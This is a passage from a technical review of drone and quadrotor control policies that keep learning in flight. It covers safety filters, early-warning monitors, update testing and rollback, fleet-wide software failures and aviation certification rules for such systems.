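
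$$J(x) = \min_{d(\cdot)} \int_0^T \ell(d_t)\,dt$$

Here $\ell$ measures the effort of the disturbance $d$ at each moment, and $T$ is the time of the crash. The fallback policy takes over when $J$ drops to a chosen budget. If effort is the size of the push, the gust uses only 0.6 m/s of the budget. Brief, strong pushes therefore use little of it, and the aircraft can fly more freely than with a filter that prepares for constant strong wind. The approach suits a payload less well, because a load that reduces braking by 2.4 m/s² does so every time the aircraft brakes and will eventually exhaust any budget.

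In a hardware test, the filter controlled a four-legged robot walking between waypoints while a Crazyflie drone turned unexpectedly into its path. The robot had a better safety rate with this filter than with the others tested, and it got closer to the final waypoint within 30 seconds. The drone flew with a separate controller, so the test doesn't show that the filter can protect a drone. As So and colleagues point out, their proof applies to the exact value of $J$, but the robot used a neural network's approximation.

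### Warning signs of approaching loss of control

A monitor that didn't rely on a model would keep working when the model was wrong. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues at Delft and Wageningen borrowed one from ecology. A lake or forest often recovers more slowly from small disturbances before it collapses into a different state, an effect known as critical slowing down. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (2026), they looked for the same effect in damaged quadrotors.

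Suppose a small deviation $x$ shrinks to a fraction $\varphi$ of its size at each time step while random noise $\varepsilon$ keeps adding new ones:

$$x_{k+1} = \varphi\,x_k + \varepsilon_k$$

The correlation between each reading and the next is then $\varphi$. After ten steps, about 35% of a deviation remains if $\varphi$ is 0.9, and about 90% if it is 0.99. At 1, the system no longer recovers, so a correlation rising towards 1 is a warning.

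The team cut the tips of propeller blades to simulate damage, then flew a quadrotor with a conventional controller 247 times at damage levels of 0, 10 or 15%. The flights included hovering, circles and rectangular paths, some in wind. The team removed slower changes from each rotor's measured speed, then calculated the correlation over a sliding window of 0.6 seconds.

At about 30% damage, this quadrotor consistently lost control and shot upwards with its rotor speeds oscillating. During demanding manoeuvres, this occasionally happened at 15%. At 10%, it followed its path almost as well as an undamaged aircraft, but the correlations had already risen. They exceeded those from undamaged aircraft in 59% of comparisons at 10% damage and 76% at 15%, where chance would give 50%.

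The increase is statistically clear, but a single reading at 10% damage would be an unreliable warning. The method looks more useful for detecting gradual change over many flights, which is how van Beers and colleagues present it. It also revealed faults that the team had not introduced. Damage to the left rotors had a larger effect than damage to the right ones, and one left motor turned out to run 5°C warmer than the others.

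In *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) used the same measure to forecast loss of control during a flight. They tested it on recordings from four quadrotors, which included 91 real losses of control. In the main tests, a very fast spin caused growing oscillations until the aircraft tilted past 90 degrees. The forecasts came up to 0.9 seconds before that point. The method also detected uncontrolled climbs on other quadrotors without retuning.

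At 7.3 m/s, an aircraft covers 6.6 m in 0.9 seconds, more than the loaded quadrotor needs to stop. But 0.9 seconds was the longest warning, and the method can't predict sudden failures such as a collision or a broken rotor. It does cover growing oscillations, which many barrier filters miss. These filters usually limit an aircraft's position or tilt but not its rotation rates or rotor speeds, so an oscillation can grow without violating any filter condition.

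None of these aircraft flew with a policy that was still learning. The correlation depends on both the aircraft and its controller, and in the propeller tests the size of the increase differed between two controllers. Each weight update could therefore shift the normal level, and a monitor using an old baseline might raise false alarms or miss real problems. Someone would need to record new healthy flights after each update or show that updates barely change the baseline.

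### When the policy and the filter fail together

Filters are worth using even when they are imperfect. In the stopping example, the filter with the wrong model still halved the speed at impact, which removed three quarters of the kinetic energy. Without a filter or a similar layer, a team that lets a policy learn near obstacles is relying on every update being good.

An argument against relying on safety filters is that they need an accurate model, an accurate state estimate and enough control authority, and one fault can remove all three. A damaged propeller produces less thrust than the model predicts, so the aircraft also brakes less effectively. Its vibration can corrupt the position estimate, as happened when an overloaded accelerometer caused the Delft racing drone to crash. The fault also puts the policy in conditions it has not encountered, so the filter is most likely to fail when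 the aircraft needs it.

A safety filter adds less protection when the same fault can make both the filter and the policy fail. If each fails on 1% of flights, both fail on one flight in 10,000 when the failures are independent, but on one in 100 when the same propeller damage causes both.

Engineers can make the layers more independent by giving the filter its own sensors and a conservative braking limit. In van Dam and van Kampen's descents, the safety controller used motion-capture cameras, so it was unaffected by errors in the policy's force estimate. Such cameras are not available outdoors, and on a small quadrotor the filter and the policy will often share a single inertial sensor.

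## How an update can make a flying system worse

A retrained policy can fly well right after an update but have lost an ability it may need later, such as flying in wind conditions it could handle before. Like model exploitation and parameter drift, this kind of harm comes from the learning itself, and a safety filter may not detect it. There seems to be no documented case of a policy update learned in flight causing an aircraft to crash, perhaps because so few aircraft have flown with one. The closest documented failures followed ordinary software updates to delivery drones and cars.

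### Forgetting an earlier wind

Pan and colleagues fit their correction to the last 2 or 5 seconds of flight. After 5 seconds of westerly wind, the buffer contains no data from the easterly wind before it. The next update trains the policy only in the westerly wind, and the reward has no term for preserving the policy's earlier behavior in the easterly wind.

If the wind changes after an update, the aircraft can fly worse than it would have without the update. Suppose a policy has learned to counter a wind that accelerates the aircraft at 0.5 m/s², and the wind then reverses. The learned correction now pushes the aircraft in the same direction as the wind, so position feedback has to counter 1 m/s² instead of the 0.5 m/s² it would have faced under the original policy. In Pan's simulation with a reversing disturbance, the policy took up to two updates to recover after each reversal, even when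 the disturbance returned to a direction the policy had flown in 15 seconds earlier.

To correct for both winds, a single residual model needs the old data as well as an input that distinguishes the winds. Without that input, the training data pair the same state and command with +0.5 in one recording and −0.5 in the other. With equal amounts of data from each wind, predicting zero gives the smallest average squared error, but it corrects for neither wind.

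### Recognizing a familiar condition

The condition estimate $z$ that Xing and colleagues give to their policy and residual model is such an input. Their system, which they call variational neural dynamics, stores real flights in a buffer that keeps growing. A recurrent network, the encoder $E$, takes the last 20 states and commands (0.4 seconds of flight) and compresses them into 12 numbers:

$$z_t = E(s_{t-20:t-1},\, a_{t-20:t-1})$$

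The encoder and the residual model train together. Each value of $z$ is used for many moments from the same stretch of flight, so it has to capture what those moments share, such as the wind. In a simulated test with calm air and eight wind directions at two speeds each, the values of $z$ clustered by wind direction and strength, even though the winds were not labeled.

The policy has to practise in these conditions too, so the simulator needs a supply of realistic values of $z$. Random numbers from a standard normal distribution are the easiest source. But the encoder might place the real winds anywhere, and a random value far from all of them could make the residual model produce forces that no wind would. Training therefore penalizes any mismatch between the two:

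$$L = L_{\text{dyn}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{mmd}}\,\text{MMD}\big(q,\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

$L_{\text{dyn}}$ is the error in predicting the aircraft's motion, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ penalizes $z$ for losing information about the recent flight. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far the encoder's values $q$ are from the normal distribution. The team phases in the MMD penalty because starting it too early can merge the encodings of different winds before the encoder has learned to separate them.

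Each simulated aircraft then gets one random value of $z$ and keeps it for the whole flight, so the policy learns which behaviour suits which condition. On the real aircraft, the encoder's estimate replaces the random value. Whenever the encoder changes, the system recalculates $z$ for every stored stretch of flight, so that the values for old and new winds stay comparable.

This let the real quadrotor recover from a familiar wind in about 1 second without a weight update, compared with 5 seconds for Pan's method. Xing and colleagues counted it as recovered once its error returned to the range from before the change and stayed there. Updating the weights improved performance more slowly. Over repeated rounds of flying and retraining in intermittent wind, the error on a figure-eight fell from about 41 to 9 cm.

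The system recovers in one second only under conditions it has already learned. The cut propeller was a new condition, so the error fell to 12 cm only after repeated rounds of flying and retraining.

Old conditions could also make up less of the training as the buffer grows. If the encoder's values match the normal distribution exactly, each condition's share of the random draws equals its share of the stored flight data. A storm that makes up 1% of the recordings would then affect only about 5 of the 512 simulated aircraft that the team typically trains on. Storing similar amounts of data from each condition would help, but someone would first have to decide what counts as a separate condition.

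The team also reports a hovering error of 3.6 cm under a strong disturbance, compared with 10.5 cm for Pan's method. The 10.5 cm figure is identical to the one from Pan's simulator, so the comparison is weak evidence about real flight. The real flights again depended on motion-capture cameras and a computer on the ground.

*ARCADE* (2025) describes another approach to sudden changes, in which the learning method looks for changes in the aircraft's behaviour as it updates its model. The training data came from nine minutes of expert flying, three minutes each with payloads of 10, 100 and 200 g. A real quadrotor then flew a figure-eight with a load swinging from a cable. Detecting a change can stop outdated data from distorting the new model, but a system that discarded the old data would have to relearn any condition that returned.

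### Policies that choose their own training data

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the next model will be inaccurate near the aircraft's limits if it is trained on a log of stable flight. It may fit every recorded flight and still fail on the first flight that goes closer to those limits.

Pan and colleagues relate their own system to performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they later learn from. Each round of retraining chooses the weights that work best on data produced under the previous weights:

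$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D(\theta_k)}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $D(\theta_k)$ is the distribution of the data when the weights are $\theta_k$, and $\ell$ is the loss. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) showed that this process settles if the loss is smooth with a single, well-defined minimum and a change in the model shifts the data only slightly.

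Suppose a policy adds thrust to make up for weak motors. The extra current lowers the battery voltage, so the next log shows a larger shortfall. If the log calls for a correction of 1 m/s², plus 0.5 for every 1 m/s² already in use, successive updates give 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approach 2. If it calls for an extra 1.2 instead of 0.5, the updates give 1, 2.2 and 3.64 and keep growing. (These figures are illustrative.)

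*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence without limiting how strongly the model affects the data, for learning rules whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A neural flight policy that trains for 1.5 seconds at a time is not guaranteed to meet either set of conditions. The evidence for this kind of runaway in flight is only theoretical.

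Even if training converges, the resulting policy can be poor. For example, a policy might always brake early, so its flights produce no data on what would happen if it braked later.

More real data can help. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models degraded after repeated training on generated text, and other work in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilized the repeated training. The growing buffer of Xing and colleagues accumulates real data, but it has none from states the aircraft has never reached. To collect such data, Pan and colleagues plan to have the policy explore where the model is uncertain. This exploration risks a crash, which Abbeel and Ng wanted to avoid with their helicopter.

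### Sensor errors learned as wind

Suppose an aircraft hovers in still air, and its measured acceleration is wrong by 0.5 m/s² in one horizontal direction. The residual model treats the difference as wind, and the retrained policy leans the other way to cancel it, by

$$\arctan\left(\frac{0.5}{9.81}\right) \approx 2.9^\circ$$

With no wind to cancel, the lean accelerates the aircraft sideways at 0.5 m/s². If the aircraft has also lost position feedback, it moves $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)(2)^2 = 1$ m in 2 seconds.

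With position feedback, the harm is smaller but harder to notice. If the controller corrects by 10 m/s² per metre, as in the payload example, the aircraft settles 5 cm from its target. New data won't correct the mistake. The aircraft is now level and stationary, so the physics model predicts no acceleration, but the sensor still reads 0.5 m/s², and the next residual model learns the same false wind.

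Xing and colleagues warn that their system could mistake sensor noise for a change in the aircraft's dynamics. They suggest giving less weight to data when the estimate of the aircraft's state is uncertain. This should help with noise, but a steady sensor bias can make the estimate wrong without making it look uncertain. Comparing independent sensors is a better defence. For example, an aircraft accelerating from rest at 0.5 m/s² would move more than 6 m in five seconds. If a sensor reports that acceleration but a position measurement shows the aircraft hovering in place, the mismatch reveals the fault.

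The danger is so far a matter of calculation, and the Zurich flights, with their accurate motion-capture positions, were unlikely to expose it.

### What the reward leaves out

Even with perfect sensors, training improves a policy only on what its reward measures. The reward used by Pan and colleagues has terms for position, velocity and command size. The speed rule of Ren and colleagues weighs speed against tracking error. Neither has a term for noise, battery charge or people nearby. Xing and colleagues penalize collisions, but the penalty can only discourage collisions with obstacles in the simulator.

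The speed rule doesn't check whether the aircraft will have enough battery left to get home, and high thrust can drain the battery much faster than hovering. The ideal power that a propeller needs rises with thrust to the power of 1.5. Ren and colleagues allowed a maximum thrust command of 25 m/s², about 2.5 times the command for hovering, and holding it would take about four times the power. Faster laps save some of that energy by ending sooner, but they may not save enough for the aircraft to get home.

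Delivery flights create problems that don't arise on a laboratory track. In November 2026, an Amazon drone left a package in a garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and struck a fibre-optic cable as it took off. According to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*, the drone lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage, injuring nobody. IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (2026) reports that the crash renewed complaints about drone noise over homes. There is no indication that the drone was learning in flight. But training a policy only to shorten such deliveries would not favour flying quietly, or avoiding a cable its sensors could not detect.

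Engineers should measure the effects that the reward omits and decide which ones the policy may worsen to gain speed. A penalty is reasonable for noise, because a little more noise can be worth a faster delivery. A hard limit in the safety filter is better for keeping the aircraft away from people and obstacles, because a large enough gain in speed can outweigh any penalty. Engineers also need to record the omitted effects before and after each update. Otherwise, a policy that tracks its path better but drains the battery sooner will look like a pure improvement.

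### One version across a fleet

Sharing what one machine learns can help the others improve. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) retrained a single policy on attempts at handling tasks by 96 robots, then sent it back to all of them. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The team tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data, which helps reveal a policy that suits only the robots it learned from.

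Sharing an update between aircraft is riskier when they have different loads or damage. A policy that has adapted to a clipped propeller would unbalance an intact quadrotor, just as the policy retrained with a 60 g payload hovers too high without it. If an update is bad for every aircraft, they may all fail at around the same time.

Ordinary software has already caused such failures. On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing a software update on its MK30 delivery drones in Pendleton, Oregon. According to The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025), one drone cut power to its propellers 66 m above the ground. A second did the same four minutes later, at about 56 m. The accident record reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* lists the probable cause as an incorrect altitude reading caused by the update.

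Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that faulty lidar readings led the software to treat the drones as landed, and that the new model lacked a backup sensor that the previous model had. It also reports that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* disputes the claim about rain because the investigators' final report found no rain in the area that day.

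Tesla had a similar problem with cars in October 2021, when it withdrew version 10.3 of its driver-assistance software less than a day after release (NDTV, 2021). The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Fixes Full Self-Driving Beta Software Issue* (2021) traces the fault to a lost connection between two chips. The vision networks then ran inconsistently and could produce false speeds for other vehicles, which could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla recalled almost 12,000 cars as a result, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 U.S. Vehicles Over Software Communication Error* (2021).

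These faults are evidence of what happens when many machines receive the same flawed version, regardless of what caused the flaw. None of them came from a policy that had learned during operation.

Releasing an update to a few aircraft first limits the damage. Amazon's drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to Mint. Suppose an update causes one crash in every 1,000 flights, and the operator needs a day after the first crash to trace the fault and withdraw the update. If the whole fleet has the update, about six more drones crash in that day. If only 1% of flights use it, there is about a 6% chance of another crash in that day. However, the first crash would take about 17 days on average, so a staged release has to be slow to catch a rare fault.

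### Testing an update before it takes control

Pan and colleagues use new weights as soon as training finishes. Several checks could come first, and most are quick enough to run in flight. The times below are estimates based on the published speeds of the Zurich systems.

| Check | Time needed | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out flight logs | Milliseconds | A model that predicts recorded motion badly | Errors in states nobody has flown through |
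| Simulated flights | About 1.5 seconds | Crashes and oscillations in known conditions | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Running the new policy without control | 2 seconds or more | Extreme or erratic commands | The effects of those commands |
| Limit on the size of a change | Milliseconds | A sudden jump in behaviour | Many small steps in the wrong direction |
| Rollback | Milliseconds, once triggered | A policy that has started to fly badly | A crash before the trigger |

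A held-out log, a recording not used in training, is best suited to testing the residual model because it contains both the commands and the motion that followed. One second kept back from a 5-second buffer is a weak test because it closely resembles the other four. Logs from other days are more independent. But if the wind was different on those days, a model that is correct for today's wind may fail the test, unless it can infer the wind as Xing's does.

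A policy trained to imitate flight logs can match them closely and still fly badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes two driving policies that both matched recorded human driving closely, but only the one that responded to pedestrians drove well on the road. The other responded to the car's own brake indicator. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes such failures to inputs that predict the recorded action well but create a feedback loop once the policy is in control. Many flight policies receive their own previous command as an input. At 50 commands a second, a policy that only repeated its last command would match most logs closely but never correct an error.

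Simulated flights test what the policy does when it is in control. Pan's system trains at about 30,000 simulated steps a second, so 299 test flights of 3 seconds each would take about 1.5 seconds. If none crashed, the crash rate in the simulator would be below 1% per flight, at 95% confidence. But a 1% crash rate every 3 seconds is about 18% a minute, so the test can rule out only seriously bad updates. The test should also include older and randomly varied corrections, to catch a policy that exploits the newest residual model.

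The new policy can also run alongside the old one, receiving the same inputs but not controlling the motors. Ren and colleagues' network takes about 0.1 milliseconds to compute each command, and a new command is due only every 20 milliseconds, so the computer has time to run both. Two seconds of flight produce 100 pairs of commands to compare. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, since the update is supposed to change something. Because the old policy is still flying the aircraft, this check can't show where the new one would take it.

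A limit on change requires the new command to stay close to the old one for every recent observation $o$:

$$\|\pi_{\text{new}}(o) - \pi_{\text{old}}(o)\| \le \delta$$

Limiting how much each update can change the thrust slows learning. The 60 g payload calls for about 3.1 m/s² of extra thrust at the target height. With a limit of 1 m/s² per update and an update every 5 seconds, the correction takes four updates, or 20 seconds. Small bad updates can also add up to a large change while each stays within the limit, so the policy needs a second limit on how far it can move from the policy used at takeoff. Low-rank updates don't provide either limit. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* describes a quadrotor that changes only low-rank parameters in flight, which reduces how many values change but doesn't limit how far each can move.

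Rollback, which restores an earlier version of the policy, is the last resort. The 273,000 weights of Pan's hovering policy take up about 1 MB, so the computer can keep an earlier version ready. Noticing the problem takes longer than switching versions. If a bad update accelerates the aircraft sideways at 0.5 m/s² and nothing corrects it, the aircraft takes about 1.2 seconds to drift 0.35 m, the error threshold that Ren and colleagues used in simulation. If the wind really has changed, the old weights may also be wrong, in which case a backup controller is safer than either policy. The system must also discard the suspect data and residual model, or the next update will repeat the mistake.

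If the simulated flights and the comparison with the old policy ran at the same time, they would add about 2 seconds to the 11.5 seconds that Pan's system can already take to respond to a new load. An aircraft that is barely staying in the air may crash in those extra 2 seconds. In Xing and colleagues' design, the policy can respond to familiar conditions without new weights, so retraining can more easily wait until the aircraft has landed, when there is time for much longer tests.

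## Approval and oversight of aircraft that learn

An aviation authority approves a specific design based on evidence its maker has gathered. An aircraft that retrains itself can change part of that design after approval. Anyone who wanted to fly one over people would have to give the authority another basis for approval, and someone would have to be responsible for the updates.

### The case for approving only a fixed design

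Before software can fly on an airliner, engineers write down what it must do, link each function to a requirement and test the software. The tests cover failures and invalid inputs, according to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

These connections also let engineers work out which requirements are affected when a programmer edits a function, and repeat the tests for those requirements. A neural network has no such connections. Pan and colleagues' hovering policy has about 273,000 weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement, and an update may change all of them. Nobody can show that the update left a particular behaviour unchanged, so every earlier test result is in doubt. Measures of test coverage, which reveal code that no test has run in conventional software, don't help either, because a single input runs practically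 the whole of a neural network.

An aircraft that learns in flight also changes its policy too often for its maker to gather enough safety evidence on any one version. To show with 95% confidence that an aircraft crashes less than once in 10,000 hours, its maker needs about 30,000 hours of flight without a crash. An aircraft that updates its policy every 5 seconds uses 240 versions in a 20-minute flight. Even if 999 out of 1,000 updates are good, about 21% of those flights will include a bad one, assuming that updates fail independently. Better average performance doesn't remove this risk, because a single bad version can cause a crash.

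Supporters of learning can reply that a frozen policy also ends up in untested situations, such as flying with a clipped propeller. Certification handles this by limiting payload and wear and grounding any aircraft that exceeds the limits. This works for conditions an inspector can find before takeoff, but not for damage in the air, after which the approved policy may be more dangerous than an updated one.

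### What regulators and standards bodies have published

Most of the relevant texts come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and two standards organizations, SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing a joint standard. The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, also affects aviation.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Learning in operation |
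|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (2024) | Guidance, not binding | No route to approval |
| EASA rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, not binding | Excluded |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | Plan, not binding | Postponed |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft of a voluntary standard | Excluded from the first issue |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding, but mostly indirect for aviation | Allowed with conditions |

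Although there are no binding rules on machine learning, makers must still meet the ordinary approval rules, using a method that the authority accepts.

In its concept paper, EASA proposes a method called learning assurance, which checks the data, the training and the trained model. Aviation equipment is graded from A, where a failure could be catastrophic (for example, by making an airliner uncontrollable), to E, where a failure would not affect safety. EASA will initially accept networks trained on labelled examples only at grade C or below. Issue 2 of the paper leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it does not cover even the frozen networks of Swift and the Delft racer.

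In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 that adds reinforcement learning and covers operations that a person supervises remotely or not at all. This is a step towards approving policies trained in a simulator, but EASA's rule proposal of November 2025 excludes learning in flight. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that learning must take place offline and that updates must go through "controlled and documented change processes".

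Retraining between flights could fit within that proposal, but the change process would limit how often it could happen and would probably take much longer than the ten minutes of computing that Swift needed. The proposal is also some way from becoming law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular kinds of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

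The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to go further. It told Halldale that it would caution against rules that could be read as giving AI systems even limited authority in safety-critical settings.

One guiding principle of the FAA's AI roadmap is to distinguish "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting (FAA, 2024). The agency warns that learning AI may adapt in ways that make it perform worse and weaken its original safety profile (quoted in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, Military & Aerospace Electronics). According to the blog post *Static vs. Dynamic*, the FAA expects methods for assuring the safety of learning AI to remain in a "discovery phase" for more than three years.

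Some of the controllers described earlier are hard to classify this way. *RAPTOR* adapts through its hidden state and Neural-Fly through a few coefficients, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. A workable test might be whether engineers can explore the full range of adaptation before approval. They can test a few coefficients at their limits and in combination, and they can fly *RAPTOR*'s one network on many aircraft, but they cannot comparably test every policy that 273,000 adjustable weights could produce.

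SAE International and EUROCAE are stricter. Their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first issue of the standard to offline learning from labelled examples, at grade C or below. The slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Neither category fits a model that was correct at takeoff and has changed since.

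The committee had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

Military aircraft fall outside EASA's rules. In the United States, the 2023 edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires new testing if machine learning changes how a system operates. This would rule out untested updates during a mission.

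### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The AI Act expressly allows high-risk systems to keep learning after they enter service. Article 15 requires their makers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs distort its later inputs. An aircraft that trains on its own flights can face this problem, as in the earlier example of thrust corrections that drain the battery.

Article 43 normally requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. But changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if its maker specified them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The maker can therefore define how far the system may change and let it learn within those limits.

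Aircraft don't benefit from this rule directly. For drones under EU aviation law, the Act sets aside most of its procedures, including Article 43. Article 108 instead requires the EU to take Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components in both drones and crewed aircraft. EASA wrote its rule proposal in response. Section 2 contains Article 15 on feedback loops but not Article 43 on changes fixed in advance. EASA could write a rule like Article 43 for aviation, but its current proposal excludes the kind of learning that would need one. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

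### Approving the update procedure

An authority could approve the procedure that produces new versions of the flight policy, rather than approving each version. The approval would specify what the procedure may change, which data the aircraft may learn from, how far the policy may move from its original behaviour, how often it may change, and which tests each new version must pass.

Medicine has a precedent in the United States, where the maker of a medical device can send the Food and Drug Administration a plan that describes future changes, how it will test them and what harm they could do. Once the agency has approved the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The agency set out this approach in 2019 in its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device*, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022.

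Under EU rules, an approved design organization can itself approve minor changes to an aircraft, following procedures that EASA has examined. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness. A new flight policy would rarely qualify, since it alters how the aircraft responds to every disturbance.

This approach answers part of the certification argument, because the procedure is itself a fixed design. Engineers can run it thousands of times in simulation, with different loads, winds and faults, and count how often it accepts a dangerous update. The count would have to be very low. If 1 in 100 proposed updates is dangerous and the tests reject 99% of those, about 1 in 10,000 accepted updates is dangerous. An aircraft that updates once before each flight would then take off with a dangerous policy about once in 10,000 flights. One that updates 240 times per flight would use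 a dangerous policy on about 1 flight in 42.

It would also be difficult to prove that the tests are good enough. To show with 95% confidence that the tests miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous updates, engineers would need about 3,000 realistic examples, and the tests would have to reject them all. Engineers would have to invent nearly all of these examples because few aircraft have flown with updates learned in the air. A fault that nobody thought to simulate could produce a kind of dangerous update that the examples didn't include.

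Approving the procedure therefore best suits small, infrequent changes. A payload correction with a fixed maximum and a test before takeoff could probably satisfy the certification argument. Existing evidence does not support approving unrestricted retraining every few seconds.

### Learning in a test area

Another option is to let the aircraft learn only where a crash can't hurt anyone. Engineers then freeze the policy, test it and submit it for approval. The version that flies over people never changes, so this fully satisfies the certification argument. However, as with practice above a safety net, the aircraft can't learn from what it encounters in service.

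To keep the aircraft inside, an outdoor test area needs a net, a tether or a way to cut the power that doesn't depend on the policy or its computer. A quadrotor that loses power 30 m above the ground at 7.3 m/s lands about 18 m further on, ignoring air resistance. If the motors keep running, it can fly about 3 km at that speed on a battery that lasts seven minutes.

Some of the learning could still use data from ordinary flights. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA's proposed Issue 3 would allow "shadow operations", in which a system gathers data in real service. A learning policy could receive the sensor data from a delivery flight while the approved policy controlled the motors. Engineers would then need the test area only to test what happens when the new policy takes control.

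### Approving the protective layer

Authorities could also focus on the safeguards around the policy. The *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024) from ECSS, Europe's space standards body, gives guidance on using trained models inside a "safety cage". ASTM F3269 covers a comparable arrangement for aircraft. The monitor and backup controller in this arrangement can be conventional software with traceable requirements, and they stay the same however often the policy changes.

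Of the ways to permit learning during ordinary flights, using an approved safety layer comes closest to meeting the certification argument, but it fails if the layer depends on something the approval did not fix. For example, an approved filter will intervene too late if it overestimates how hard a loaded quadrotor can brake. The approval would therefore have to cover the payload limits and the sensors as well as the software.

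The policy also determines how often the aircraft needs the layer. Suppose the backup controller fails to recover the aircraft in 1 of every 1,000 handovers. If a frozen policy causes one handover in 1,000 hours, the aircraft crashes about once in a million hours. If a learning policy causes one handover an hour, it crashes about once in 1,000 hours, even though the approved layer is the same. An authority would therefore need to set a maximum handover rate, and learning would have to stop if the aircraft exceeded it.

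Even with a good layer, EASA doesn't currently relax its demands on the network. Makers can normally accept a lower grade for some components if an independent component guards against their failure, but in Issue 2 EASA rules this out for items in the AI part of a system. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the proposed Issue 3 would allow a reduction of one grade for AI that is shown to make operations safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic. A maker could try to use this for an aircraft that learns, but would need crash statistics that no flight-learning project has yet collected.

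### A record of every version

Each of these routes needs a record of which policy was flying and how it was produced. EASA wants recorded data to monitor safety during service and to investigate accidents. For a frozen network, investigators need one copy of the weights and the inputs from each flight. If the network learns in flight, they also need every later set of weights, the exact time each came into use, the data and residual model used to produce it, and its test results.

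A 64 GB memory card could store every version of the policy from more than 200 flights of 20 minutes, since each flight produces 240 versions of about 1 MB each, or roughly 260 MB in total. The recorder should save the weights as well as the data. Training on a graphics processor doesn't always give identical results when repeated, so an investigator who had only the data might reconstruct a slightly different policy from the one in use when the aircraft crashed.

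With a full record, investigators can replay the last commands and also test what caused a fault. If they suspect that a faulty sensor reading caused a bad update, they can remove that stretch of data, repeat the training and check whether the fault disappears. They should repeat the training several times both with and without the data, so that they don't mistake random variation for an effect of removing the data.

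The record also has to cover slow changes. In Halldale, EASA describes a duty to choose measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. An operator could compare each aircraft's policy with the approved version in the same simulated flights every week. This would reveal large differences that had built up through small changes.

### Someone who can stop the learning

A person watching the aircraft cannot review updates that arrive every 5 seconds. At 7.3 m/s, the aircraft covers about 15 m in the 2 seconds that person might need to notice a problem and react. EASA (2026) argues in a conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough unless the role is workable, with training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover.

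Automatic limits would have to stop the learning in an emergency. The person in charge would decide whether an aircraft may learn during a flight, halt learning across a fleet when a pattern of faults appears, and decide when it may resume. That person shouldn't need permission for these decisions from the team whose delivery times improve with each update.

In the X-15 accident, the procedure called for disengaging the adaptive controller, but nobody did so in time. Besides the authority to stop, an operator therefore needs clear conditions for stopping and should rehearse applying them.

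Stopping the learning leaves the latest weights in control, and they may be the problem. The aircraft therefore also needs a way to return to the last approved weights, which should be stored where the learning software can't overwrite them. Those weights are approved only for certain loads and levels of damage. If the aircraft is outside those limits, restoring them doesn't return it to an approved condition, and it should land as soon as it safely can.

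### Responsibility for an accident after an update

In roadmap passages quoted by Military & Aerospace Electronics, the FAA makes the system's designer and the AI developer, "not the AI itself", responsible for meeting requirements. Responsibility is fairly clear for a fixed design but less so if the aircraft learns, because the operator then also shapes the control policy by choosing where the aircraft flies and what it carries, and a supplier may provide the training software or the computer that runs it.

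EASA has not settled who is responsible for highly automated aircraft. In Issue 2, it assumes that accountability stays the same as long as a person oversees the system, and it leaves guidance on the transfer of full authority for later. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says authorities should ask applicants who remains responsible under advanced automation.

EU law is more definite on compensation. A new product liability directive applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can't avoid liability merely because a defect appeared after the sale, if the defect came from software under the manufacturer's control. Under the preamble, such software includes machine-learning algorithms. The directive helps injured people claim compensation, but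 it doesn't specify who should have checked the update beforehand.

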